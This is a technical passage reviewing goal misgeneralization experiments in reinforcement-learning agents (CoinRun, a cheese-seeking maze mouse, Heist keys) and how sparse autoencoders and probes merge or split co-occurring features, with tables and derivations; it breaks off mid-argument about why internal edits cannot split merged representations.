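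*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about the CoinRun experiments, applies these tools to the agent from the 2020 study. That agent also ran past moved coins. On ordinary levels, the coin received positive attribution, and one direction appeared to detect coins. On levels with moved coins, the coin generally received no positive attribution. The images that activated several directions most strongly contained coins, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no direction seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive". The result was clearer when the researchers followed the critic's estimate through a whole level. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than in response to the coin.

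It is tempting to conclude that the apparent coin detector was really a detector for coins at the end of a level. In a comment on the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin, but raised several objections to the analysis of its internals:

- The agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun that looks slightly different, so the test images were unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position.
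- The researchers used the altered levels both to choose the important directions and to measure attribution. A coin direction could still exist and have some effect on the critic, but be too weak to be chosen. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring attribution on the altered ones.
- If the coin direction did have less effect on the critic, the cause could be that moved coins activated it less or that the critic gave it less weight. Hilton thought both probably contributed.
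- The images that activate a direction most strongly are extreme cases. Coins may appear in most of them even if the direction depends only slightly on coins. In the 2020 study, buzzsaws appeared in all the example images for one feature, although the feature was often active for platforms without buzzsaws.

The third objection matters most here. Attribution to the critic's output combines how strongly the coin activates the direction with how much weight the critic gives that direction. If moved coins activate the direction less, the layer's record of the coin depends on the coin's surroundings, but if the critic only gives the direction less weight, the layer may still record the coin perfectly well. The ordinary levels can't distinguish these two explanations either, because they contain no coin without a wall.

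For the later paper, Langosco and colleagues computed attribution for individual pixels. The end wall received a large share of the attribution, and the coin did so only occasionally. They concluded that the wall appeared more important to the critic but the coin might still matter somewhat.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made a mistake, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. The 2021 study, by contrast, found that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way. Both findings could be right, because the studies examined different agents with different methods. A method that detects unusual activations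 could also miss a coin that the network represents only weakly.

### The maze agent and its cheese channels

Researchers have learned more from another agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, a mouse that earns its reward by finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, so the proxy in this game is the top-right corner.

The cheese was always near the corner, but it could be on different squares of the region, so the two were less tightly linked than CoinRun's coin and wall. The mouse had to reach the right square to get the reward, so gradient descent could favor representing the cheese's position as well as the corner. This is an interpretation, but results from agents trained with other region sizes fit it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents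 trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue it outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, although they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The 5×5 agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent.

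A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels with positive activations at the cheese's location. To test whether these "cheese channels" affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

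Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, this had nearly the same effect as hiding the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a maze altered so that a path reached the extreme top-right square. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for that corner. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at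 the same time produced both effects.

This is good evidence that the cheese and the corner are partly causally separate in this layer. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not reduce corner-seeking, so either the separation is incomplete or the edits are imperfect. Building the cheese vector also required inputs that separated the two cues, since every training maze contained cheese.

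### Channel 121

Later in the same network, the separation is less clear. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley examined the last convolutional layer by comparing two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channels 121 and 73 both differed strongly between the mazes. The activations of channel 121 summed to a high value when the way was up, and those of channel 73 did so when it was right.

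Betley then placed the mouse on decision squares, where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, and kept only mazes in which the channel's sum was above 30. The table gives percentages of these mazes. "That way" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

| Channel and cheese position | Cheese is that way, mouse goes that way | Corner is that way, mouse goes that way | Cheese is that way, mouse doesn't go | Corner is that way, mouse doesn't go |
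|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121, inside the training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121, outside it | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73, inside the training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73, outside it | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When the cheese was in the training region and channel 121 had a high value, the cheese was almost always up and the corner was not, so the channel doesn't simply track the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel's value was high, the corner was up in 61 per cent of mazes and the cheese in only 39 per cent, but the mouse still went up in 95 per cent of them. The later layers apparently respond to the channel the same way whether the cheese or the corner produces its value.

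To test whether the channel makes the mouse go up, Betley set it to zero throughout 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The edited agent found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, compared with 40 per cent for the original.

| | Original agent found the cheese | Original agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited agent found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
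| Edited agent did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

(The published percentages add up to 98.) The edit helped in far more mazes than it harmed, so the channel pushes the mouse upwards, and in these mazes that is usually a mistake.

The results suggest a partial merger, in which channel 121 carries both "the cheese is up" and "the corner is up" and the later layers don't distinguish them. They don't prove it, because channel 121 is in the last convolutional layer, close to the output, and may only represent the action of going up. Earlier layers could represent the cheese and the corner separately and combine them only when choosing a direction, which any agent with two goals must eventually do because it can move only one way at a time. The cheese channels halfway through the network support this explanation.

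The zeroing test can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom, whether the push comes from a merged goal, from the corner alone or from an action signal. Betley also warns that the contrast between the two sets of mazes is partly due to distance, because decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

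Even if one channel merges the two cues, the layer as a whole may still represent them separately. When Betley zeroed 16 important channels in one maze, the mouse's behaviour changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese, so the information is spread over many channels. A stronger test would compare "cheese up" with "corner up" in mazes matched for distance, and check whether any function of the whole layer can tell the two apart.

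Betley suggests, in what the post calls a wild guess, that channel 121 came to respond to both the corner and the cheese because of the order in which the mouse learned them. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and then begun to learn about the cheese. Once it succeeded in every training maze, nothing in training would have removed the old goal. This would be a form of gradient starvation.

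### Keys that always come in the same order

In Heist, another maze game, the agent collects up to three keys to open locks and then reaches a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. In 2026, researchers trained a small convolutional network on this game and looked for channels that tracked particular keys, like the cheese channels in the earlier agent, but in the later layers they mostly found shared channels.

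In a maze with a single junction, where only the object at the end of one arm was changed, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different average levels. During an episode, the activations for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers. This resembles the one-number code h = a + 2b, in which the cues share a direction and differ only in the size of the activation.

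The researchers then placed all four objects in a cross-shaped maze without locks, so that the agent could go to any of them first. Normally it chose the blue key 93 per cent of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it chose the green key 94 per cent of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it chose the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze after these edits.

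They explain the switch to green by how activations change during play. Areas the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant to the whole layer therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

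This could be an effect of co-occurrence, although the researchers don't interpret it that way. In training, the colour of the next key corresponded to the stage of play, because the agent never had to seek the green key while a blue one remained. The network could therefore perform the task without representing the two separately, and an edit that changed the apparent stage would also change the target. This interpretation fits the switch to green, but it doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key, since that should imitate an earlier stage. The researchers are also uncertain why this happens.

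The shared channels also have a simpler possible explanation. The agent has to respond to every target in the same way, by going to it, so the network might reuse the same channels whatever order the keys came in. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent avoided those arms and went to the remaining one, whichever objects the arms contained. These activations therefore seem to mark places to visit more than particular keys. Training a second agent on levels with the keys in random order would help distinguish the two explanations.

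The agent did not merge the keys in the strict sense. Linear probes identified the current target with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy in the second, third and fourth of the convolutional layers tested. But if the probes were trained on ordinary play, they could have identified the target from the stage of the game, without any information about colour.

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two layers to check whether the shared channels contained separate features for the keys. The SAEs reproduced the activations well enough for the agent to play about as well as before, but they did not learn a separate latent for each object. Raising a single latent could send the agent to different objects, depending on the value. Most of the values that worked were far outside the normal range, so this test is better evidence of what the later weights can do than of what happens in ordinary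 play. The absence of separate latents also does not prove that the network had no separate features, because an SAE can combine features that occur together.

### When both cues are visible features

The coin and the wall are different kinds of cue, as are the cheese and the corner. Other experiments make two visible properties of the goal coincide, such as its colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs.

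Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained 12 agents, each on mazes with a single type of goal, such as a red cross, and then tested them on pairs of objects with other combinations of colour and shape. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. When agents went on to train with another goal that shared a feature with the first, that feature gained strength, and the new goal's other feature gained less than it would have otherwise. All these experiments measured choices, so they don't show whether an agent that follows shape has also stored colour.

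The way the input encodes cues can affect which cue an agent follows. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish. When the input had six channels for the dish's position and one for the cheese's, standard training was much more likely to produce a mouse that pursued the dish than when each object had one channel. The one-layer model offers a rough explanation. In that model, a cue with more inputs gets more of the response, so the dish alone would produce six sevenths of the response and the cheese alone one seventh.

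### How rare separating levels can be

In three games, including the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy. They tried shares of 0 and 100 per cent, and others from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Standard training draws levels from a fixed mixture, so the agent sees these levels in proportion to their share of the mixture.

| Game | Goal | Proxy | Separating levels needed for standard training to produce the goal |
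|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese | Top-left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese | Dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin | Moving right | 2% was enough, and they tested no smaller share |

So a small number of levels that separate the goal from the proxy may not be enough to prevent the agent from learning to pursue the proxy. The paper explains this with a simple bound. Let α be the share of separating levels, and scale the rewards so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent.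 The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on which solution gradient descent finds first.

Longer training should reduce ε, and it helped a little. When 0.1 per cent of levels were separating levels, the dish agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most of the alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

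These thresholds describe only the agents' behaviour. Like the image classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with 1 per cent exceptions, an agent might store the cheese's position even when its training includes too small a share of separating levels for it to start pursuing the cheese. The experiments on rare levels did not include probes that could test this.

The alternative methods make separating levels more common during training. They are based on regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward on a level and the reward the agent can expect:

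regret = (best possible expected reward) − (agent's expected reward)

Minimax regret training aims to make the agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible. A second algorithm searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese and dish are apart, so those levels soon make up a larger share of its training. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1 per cent of levels separated the cheese from the dish, standard training failed but all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese. The strongest method, which also made altered copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested.

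Without that exact calculation, the same method did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests because it misidentified which levels had high regret. The methods in the main experiments also needed the mixture to contain some separating levels. A variant succeeded even when there were none, because it could create them by moving the cheese.

Armstrong and colleagues instead had their agent explore, without rewards, 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved away from the right-hand end. ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, compared saved images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and proposed two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. After a person chose the coin and the agent trained further on that goal, it reached the coin in 71.7 per cent of test levels, up from 59.1. Inputs that separate the cues can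 therefore help even without reward labels, provided that someone can say which goal was intended. Because ACE worked from saved images, its success does not show whether the original agent had stored the coin.

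## How feature-finding tools merge or split co-occurring features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show one feature where the network has two. SAE training favours describing a network's activations with few active latents, and a single latent is often the sparsest way to describe two cues that always appear together. The SAEs trained on the key-collecting agent did not learn a separate latent for each key. This could be because the agent does not represent the keys separately or because the SAEs merged them.

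### Why one latent can be cheaper than two

A common version of the SAE objective is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h, and fᵢ is the value of latent i. The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually fix the length of every latent's direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by combining tiny latent values with very long directions.

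Suppose a layer represents a coin along a unit vector u and a wall along an orthogonal unit vector v. The coin and wall always appear together at strength 1, so they always add u + v to the activation.

| Latents in the SAE | Values when both objects are present | Squared error | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along u, one along v | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| One along (u + v)/√2 | √2 | 0 | √2λ |

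Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined latent reduces the penalty by 29 per cent. The penalty also pulls latent values slightly below those in the table, but the combined latent still has the lower penalty. Some SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active at once, which also favours the combined latent because it uses one place instead of two. The network in this example represents the cues in directions at right angles to each other, so the merger exists only in the SAE.

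The result is less clear-cut if the cues have shared-support co-occurrence, with strengths a and b that vary independently between 0 and 1. A single combined latent then loses the difference between them. This adds 1/12 to the average squared error and cuts the penalty by about 0.29λ, so merging lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.28. But an SAE with a third latent available can keep the two separate latents and add a combined one. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, it can set the combined latent to 0.71 and the coin latent to 0.3, for a total activation of 1.01 instead of the 1.3 needed with separate latents alone. On average, this lowers the penalty by about a fifth with no loss of accuracy. The SAE may therefore contain a combined feature alongside the two that the network uses.

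Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the L1 penalty generally favors latents for common combinations of features. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features, two common ones that often occur together and one rare one. The SAE may give one latent to each common feature alone and the third to their combination, leaving out the rare feature. This reduces the L1 penalty only if the two single-feature latents switch off when both features are present, which is possible with negative encoder weights. If all feature strengths are 1 and the L1 coefficient λ is 0.1, this solution has the lower loss once the combination is about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A wider SAE may not help, because common features can combine in many proportions, and the SAE may use the extra latents for those.

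The common features in this example sometimes appear alone, so each still needs its own latent. Cues that always occur together can share one latent, which frees another to represent something else.

### Which directions are the true ones?

A month later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Every input in their data combined one of two x features with one of two y features. They trained a toy autoencoder with two hidden dimensions, which placed the x features at opposite ends of one line and the y features at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. They then trained SAEs on the toy autoencoder's activations.

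The latents mostly pointed along the diagonals, so each represented a combination, such as the second x feature with the first y feature. Changing the learning rate and the penalty by a factor of 100 did not reliably prevent this, and the combinations were even cleaner when the two features' strengths varied independently. When three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, the SAEs found the original directions more often, but still not consistently. Anders and colleagues also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on latents whose directions are not perpendicular, but it didn't help because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four original directions.

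One commenter on the post objected that this was not a failure, because many pairs of perpendicular directions can describe the same plane and nothing in the activations identified the pair the researchers had in mind when they made the data. Another argued from the comparison of 2 and √2 that the data favour the diagonals. The runs with single-feature inputs partly answer the objection, since those inputs lie along the original directions. However, Till noted that many of the SAEs had not found the best solution to their own objective, possibly because such small models get stuck easily.

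The toy autoencoder's output layer reads each feature along its own direction, so the network's weights identify the original directions even when its activations don't. An ordinary SAE trains only on activations and has no information about how later layers use them. If two cues always have identical values, their joint contribution to the activations lies along a single line. One latent then describes the activations correctly, but it misses the two separate directions that the output layer reads.

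### Four errors with different causes

Researchers have described several ways in which SAEs misreport features, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

| Error | What the SAE does | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A latent for a specific feature also takes over a general one, whose own latent then stays off | Pressure for sparsity when one feature occurs only with another |
| Hedging | A latent for one feature includes part of another that has no latent | Too few latents for correlated features |
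| Wrong sparsity setting | Many latents mix correlated features | Too few or too many latents active at once |
| Splitting | Several latents share a single feature | Latents to spare |

#### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated the first error with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, still in 5 per cent of inputs. The second latent then pointed along the sum of the two features. The first latent still pointed along the first feature but stayed off whenever the second was present, so the SAE used one latent for both features. Its reconstruction remained perfect.

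The same thing happens with spelling in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE for this model has a latent that is active for most words starting with S, but not for "short". A different latent for the word "short" contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent's cosine with a probe for starting with S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

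Absorption is a partial version of the merging that perfect co-occurrence would produce. In the toy data, the first feature often appeared alone, so its latent still responded to those inputs. If the feature had never appeared alone, its latent would have had no inputs to respond to, and only the combined latent would have remained.

#### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* uses SAEs with a single latent to study a different problem, which occurs when an SAE is too narrow. In the nested example described earlier, the first feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the second in 5 per cent. The latent aligned mainly with the first feature but also partly with the second, with a cosine about a quarter as large.

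This proportion comes from minimizing the squared error. Without biases or a sparsity penalty, the best direction for a single latent is the leading eigenvector of the average of hhᵀ. Here that average is the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), and the second component of its leading eigenvector is 0.24 times the first. If the features always occurred together at equal strength, all four entries of the matrix would be equal, and the latent would weight the features equally.

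A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging between nested features, because including the second feature in the latent never activates it on additional inputs. A stronger penalty can help if each feature sometimes occurs alone. When the second feature was present in 20 per cent of inputs with the first and 10 per cent of those without it, the latent mixed the features under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. An SAE with two latents recovered both features. The absorption experiment also used two latents, but its second feature never appeared without the first. Inputs that contain either feature alone therefore seem to matter as much as the number of latents.

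The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the existing latents' directions shifted along the new ones. A shift suggests that the old latents had been representing features that had no latents of their own. The shifts became much smaller as the SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but they stayed above the level expected from noise. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

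#### The wrong sparsity setting

Even an SAE with enough latents can mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that used an average of two latents per input recovered all five features. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with.

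In a larger test with 50 features, each input contained 11 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE limited to five active latents and compared it with one built from the true feature directions under the same limit. The trained SAE mixed features but had a lower squared error, 2.73 compared with 4.88, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error would pick it. Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixed features, though many latents were still correct. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

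#### Splitting

Feature-finding tools can also make the reverse error and report several features where the network has one. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They detect such cases by training a probe on the best latent and then on the best two. If accuracy rises sharply, as it did for this letter, the two latents probably share one feature. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because both halves are easy to recognise.

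In an early study, researchers at Anthropic found latents that are harder to classify, such as "the word 'the' in mathematical prose" and "the word 'the' in physics writing". They suggested that wider SAEs might be approaching the model's true, very fine-grained features. Till suggested instead that the model has one feature for the word and one for each subject, and that each latent combines the word feature with a subject feature. If so, the SAE has split the feature for "the" across several latents and merged it with a subject feature in each one.

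Researchers can look for latents that combine several concepts by training a second, smaller SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. Earlier work used this method to split a latent for "Einstein" into latents for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained both SAEs together and penalised the first whenever the second could easily reconstruct its latents. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6 per cent, but it also increased the squared reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent.

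In the ordinary SAE, for example, one latent covered both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". With the penalty, each meaning had its own latent, but these were not clearly easier to interpret, scoring 0.68 and 0.17 compared with 0.73 for the original. A single use of "too" rarely has both meanings, so co-occurrence is unlikely to explain why the ordinary SAE combined them.

### When training neither recovers features nor merges them

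In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) poses an open mathematical problem about activations that are sums of feature directions, where the features' occurrences are correlated. Levine asks when every dictionary that minimises the SAE objective contains the true directions, and when it merges features that occur together. Ordinary training may not find such an optimal dictionary.

A companion problem specifies an experiment, and Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, carried out part of it. The data contained 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each was present in 1 in 32 inputs, with a strength between 1 and 2. Some or all of the features formed nested pairs, in which the second could appear only with the first and was present in 1 in 1,024 inputs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with different starting weights, penalties, widths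 and shares of nested pairs, and set strict criteria for two outcomes:

- A full recovery required every feature to have its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between their directions.
- A merger required a latent to lie within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each and a cosine of at most 0.9 with either one.

None of the 200 SAEs met either criterion. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but only 0.42 per cent of features across all runs had a matching latent. In a typical run, the median feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its best latent, depending on the settings. That is better than the roughly 0.35 expected from 256 random directions, but far from a match. The SAEs also spread each input over many latents. The share of active latents was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features, though this counts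 any value above 10⁻⁸, so some of those latents may have contributed almost nothing. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

Doubling the number of training updates in one setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches across all 165 combinations of settings, also produced no full recoveries and no mergers. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but even then only 3.6 per cent of features had a match. Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference, but nesting also made the second feature in each pair rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

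For two nested features, mathematicians have proved that the best dictionary has one latent along the first feature and another along the sum of the two, which is the pattern found in absorption. The proof assumes exact coding, meaning that a separate calculation finds the optimal set of latent values for every activation. A real SAE computes these values with a single layer of weights. The SAEs in Plascencia's experiment also had 256 overlapping features and a finite dataset, and gradient descent may not have found their best solution. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters, but it does show that a theorem about the best dictionary may not describe the dictionary that training produces.

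The comparison of 2 with √2 has the same limitation. It shows which of two solutions has the lower loss, but not that an SAE will find either. The toy SAEs that showed absorption had only four features, all at right angles, so their task was much easier than that of SAEs with 256 overlapping features. Plascencia's data also contained no perfect co-occurrence, because the first feature in each nested pair usually appeared without the second.

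### Correlated concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues trained several tools on their labelled sentences. The labels for voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area has four (science, news, fantasy or other). In the main experiment, they set the correlation between positive sentiment and science to target levels from 0 to 1. They then scored every tool by the mean correlation coefficient on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

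| Tool | How it works | Effect of correlated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Learns from labels for one concept value at a time | Best scores up to a correlation of 0.9, but declining after 0.5 |
| SpADE SAE | Activates latents according to the distance between the activation and learned points | Steady up to 0.5, then declining |
| Top-K SAE | Keeps only the 128 most active latents | Good scores overall, but weaker on positive sentiment |
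| ReLU SAE | Uses an L1 penalty | Similar or lower scores than the best SAEs |
| Sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) | Learns from differences between pairs of activations | Steady up to 1.0 |

A second experiment paired the past tense with the passive voice, and the probes' scores dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the labelled sentences, and they detected the past tense much better.

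Mueller and colleagues also found that most SAE latents tracked a single concept, which counts as good disentanglement. But each concept was spread over many latents, and it generally took about ten latents to recover a concept nearly as well as a probe on the full activation. The typical error was therefore splitting, even though the experiment was designed to provoke mergers.

### Steering one concept moves others

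Despite the good disentanglement scores, changing the best latent for one concept often changed other concepts too. To measure these side effects, the researchers set the latent to five times its highest value in training. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity score divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in values of the other three concepts. A score of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect.

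| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a score of 0.3, the side effects total more than three times the intended effect, though they are spread over seven to nine other values. The best single latents scored up to 1.29, so some concepts could be steered fairly selectively.

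Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, so correlated training data can't be the main reason for the side effects. Interactions between latents can't be the main reason either, because the separate effects of steering two latents predicted their joint effect almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98).

A latent that detects a concept in the input may be the wrong one for controlling it in the output, so the researchers repeated the test with the latents that most influenced the final-layer probes. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. Part of the problem may be the size of the edit, because five times the highest value seen in training is far outside a latent's normal range.

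In a few examples of generated text, training on completely correlated concepts did seem to affect steering. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards science as it continued a story that began "Once upon a time". The model wrote about a girl with a genetic disorder when they used a latent from uncorrelated data. When they used one from completely correlated data, it added a positive note to the medical subject, writing about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition.

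### How one tool coped with a correlation of 1.0

Mueller and colleagues state that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. This is consistent with the SSAE's scores staying steady up to a correlation of 1.0.

The SSAE trains on the difference between the activations of two sentences, and it also assumes that only a few concepts change within a pair. If both sentences are positive, but one is about science and the other is fantasy, the difference reflects the change of subject, not sentiment.

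Sentence pairs that differ in only one of the two concepts exist because the correlation applied only to particular values of those concepts. According to the paper's description of the data, sentiment still varied evenly in sentences that were not about science. So even if every science sentence were positive, about a third of the others would be too, and the science sentences would be nested within the positive ones. The SSAE could then isolate the subject using two positive sentences on different subjects, and the sentiment using two fantasy sentences with different sentiments. If sentences had been positive exactly when they were about science, every pair that changed one would also have changed the other, and the differences could not have separated the two. With nesting, and with science making up a quarter of the sentences, the ordinary correlation coefficient between "science" and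 "positive" would be only about 0.58. The exact mixture at the 1.0 setting is uncertain because the researchers selected sentences to match each target correlation as closely as possible.

A steady score is also weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because two concepts can both score well on the same latent. For example, a single latent equal to the sum of "science" and "positive" would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each, even in test sentences where the two are independent.

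The SSAE only had to find a distinction that the language models had probably already learned from ordinary text. A tool would not have this advantage when applied to a network trained only on data where the cues always occur together.

### Which cue a probe reads

Unlike SAEs, probes are trained on labels, but labels can't distinguish two cues that always occur together. If every training picture shows both a coin and a wall or neither, the labels for "coin present" and "wall present" are identical. Training a probe on each set of labels, with the same procedure and random seed, will then produce two probes that differ only in name.

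When the coin and the wall always appear together, a probe trained to find coins can be perfectly accurate whichever cue it reads, and standard training methods tend to use both. How much each cue counts depends on how strongly the layer stores it. Suppose the layer stores the coin along u and the wall along v, at right angles, and the probe's score is w·h plus a constant, where h is the layer's activation vector. If nothing else in the pictures varies, w points along u + v, so a coin alone raises the score in proportion to ‖u‖² and a wall alone in proportion to ‖v‖². If v is three times as long as u, the wall accounts for nine tenths of the response. The probe would then mostly detect walls, even though the layer stores the coin separately and a different probe could read it. Lampinen and colleagues found that easier cues often account for more of a layer's variance, so probes trained on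 labels that match both cues will tend to favour the easier one.

Levine recommends changing the activation along a probe's direction to test whether the network uses that direction. But with matched labels, the direction blends u and v. Changing the activation along it changes the coin and wall representations together, so any effect on the output could come from either.

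## Why no internal edit can split a merged representation

If a probe's direction blends coin and wall, an experimenter can collect better pictures and look for a purer direction. The search can succeed only if the layer stores the two cues separately. If the layer has merged them, no purer direction exists, and any edit at that layer that changes the network's response to a coin will change its response to a wall in the same way.

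### The argument

Let A and B again be inputs that are identical except that A contains only the first cue and B only the second. The argument has three premises about a layer L:

1. L merges the cues, so h(A) = h(B).
2. Everything after L depends on the input only through h, so the output for an input x is F(h(x)) for some function F.
3. An edit at L is a function e of the activation, and it changes the output to F(e(h(x))).

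The first premise gives e(h(A)) = e(h(B)), and therefore

F(e(h(A))) = F(e(h(B))).

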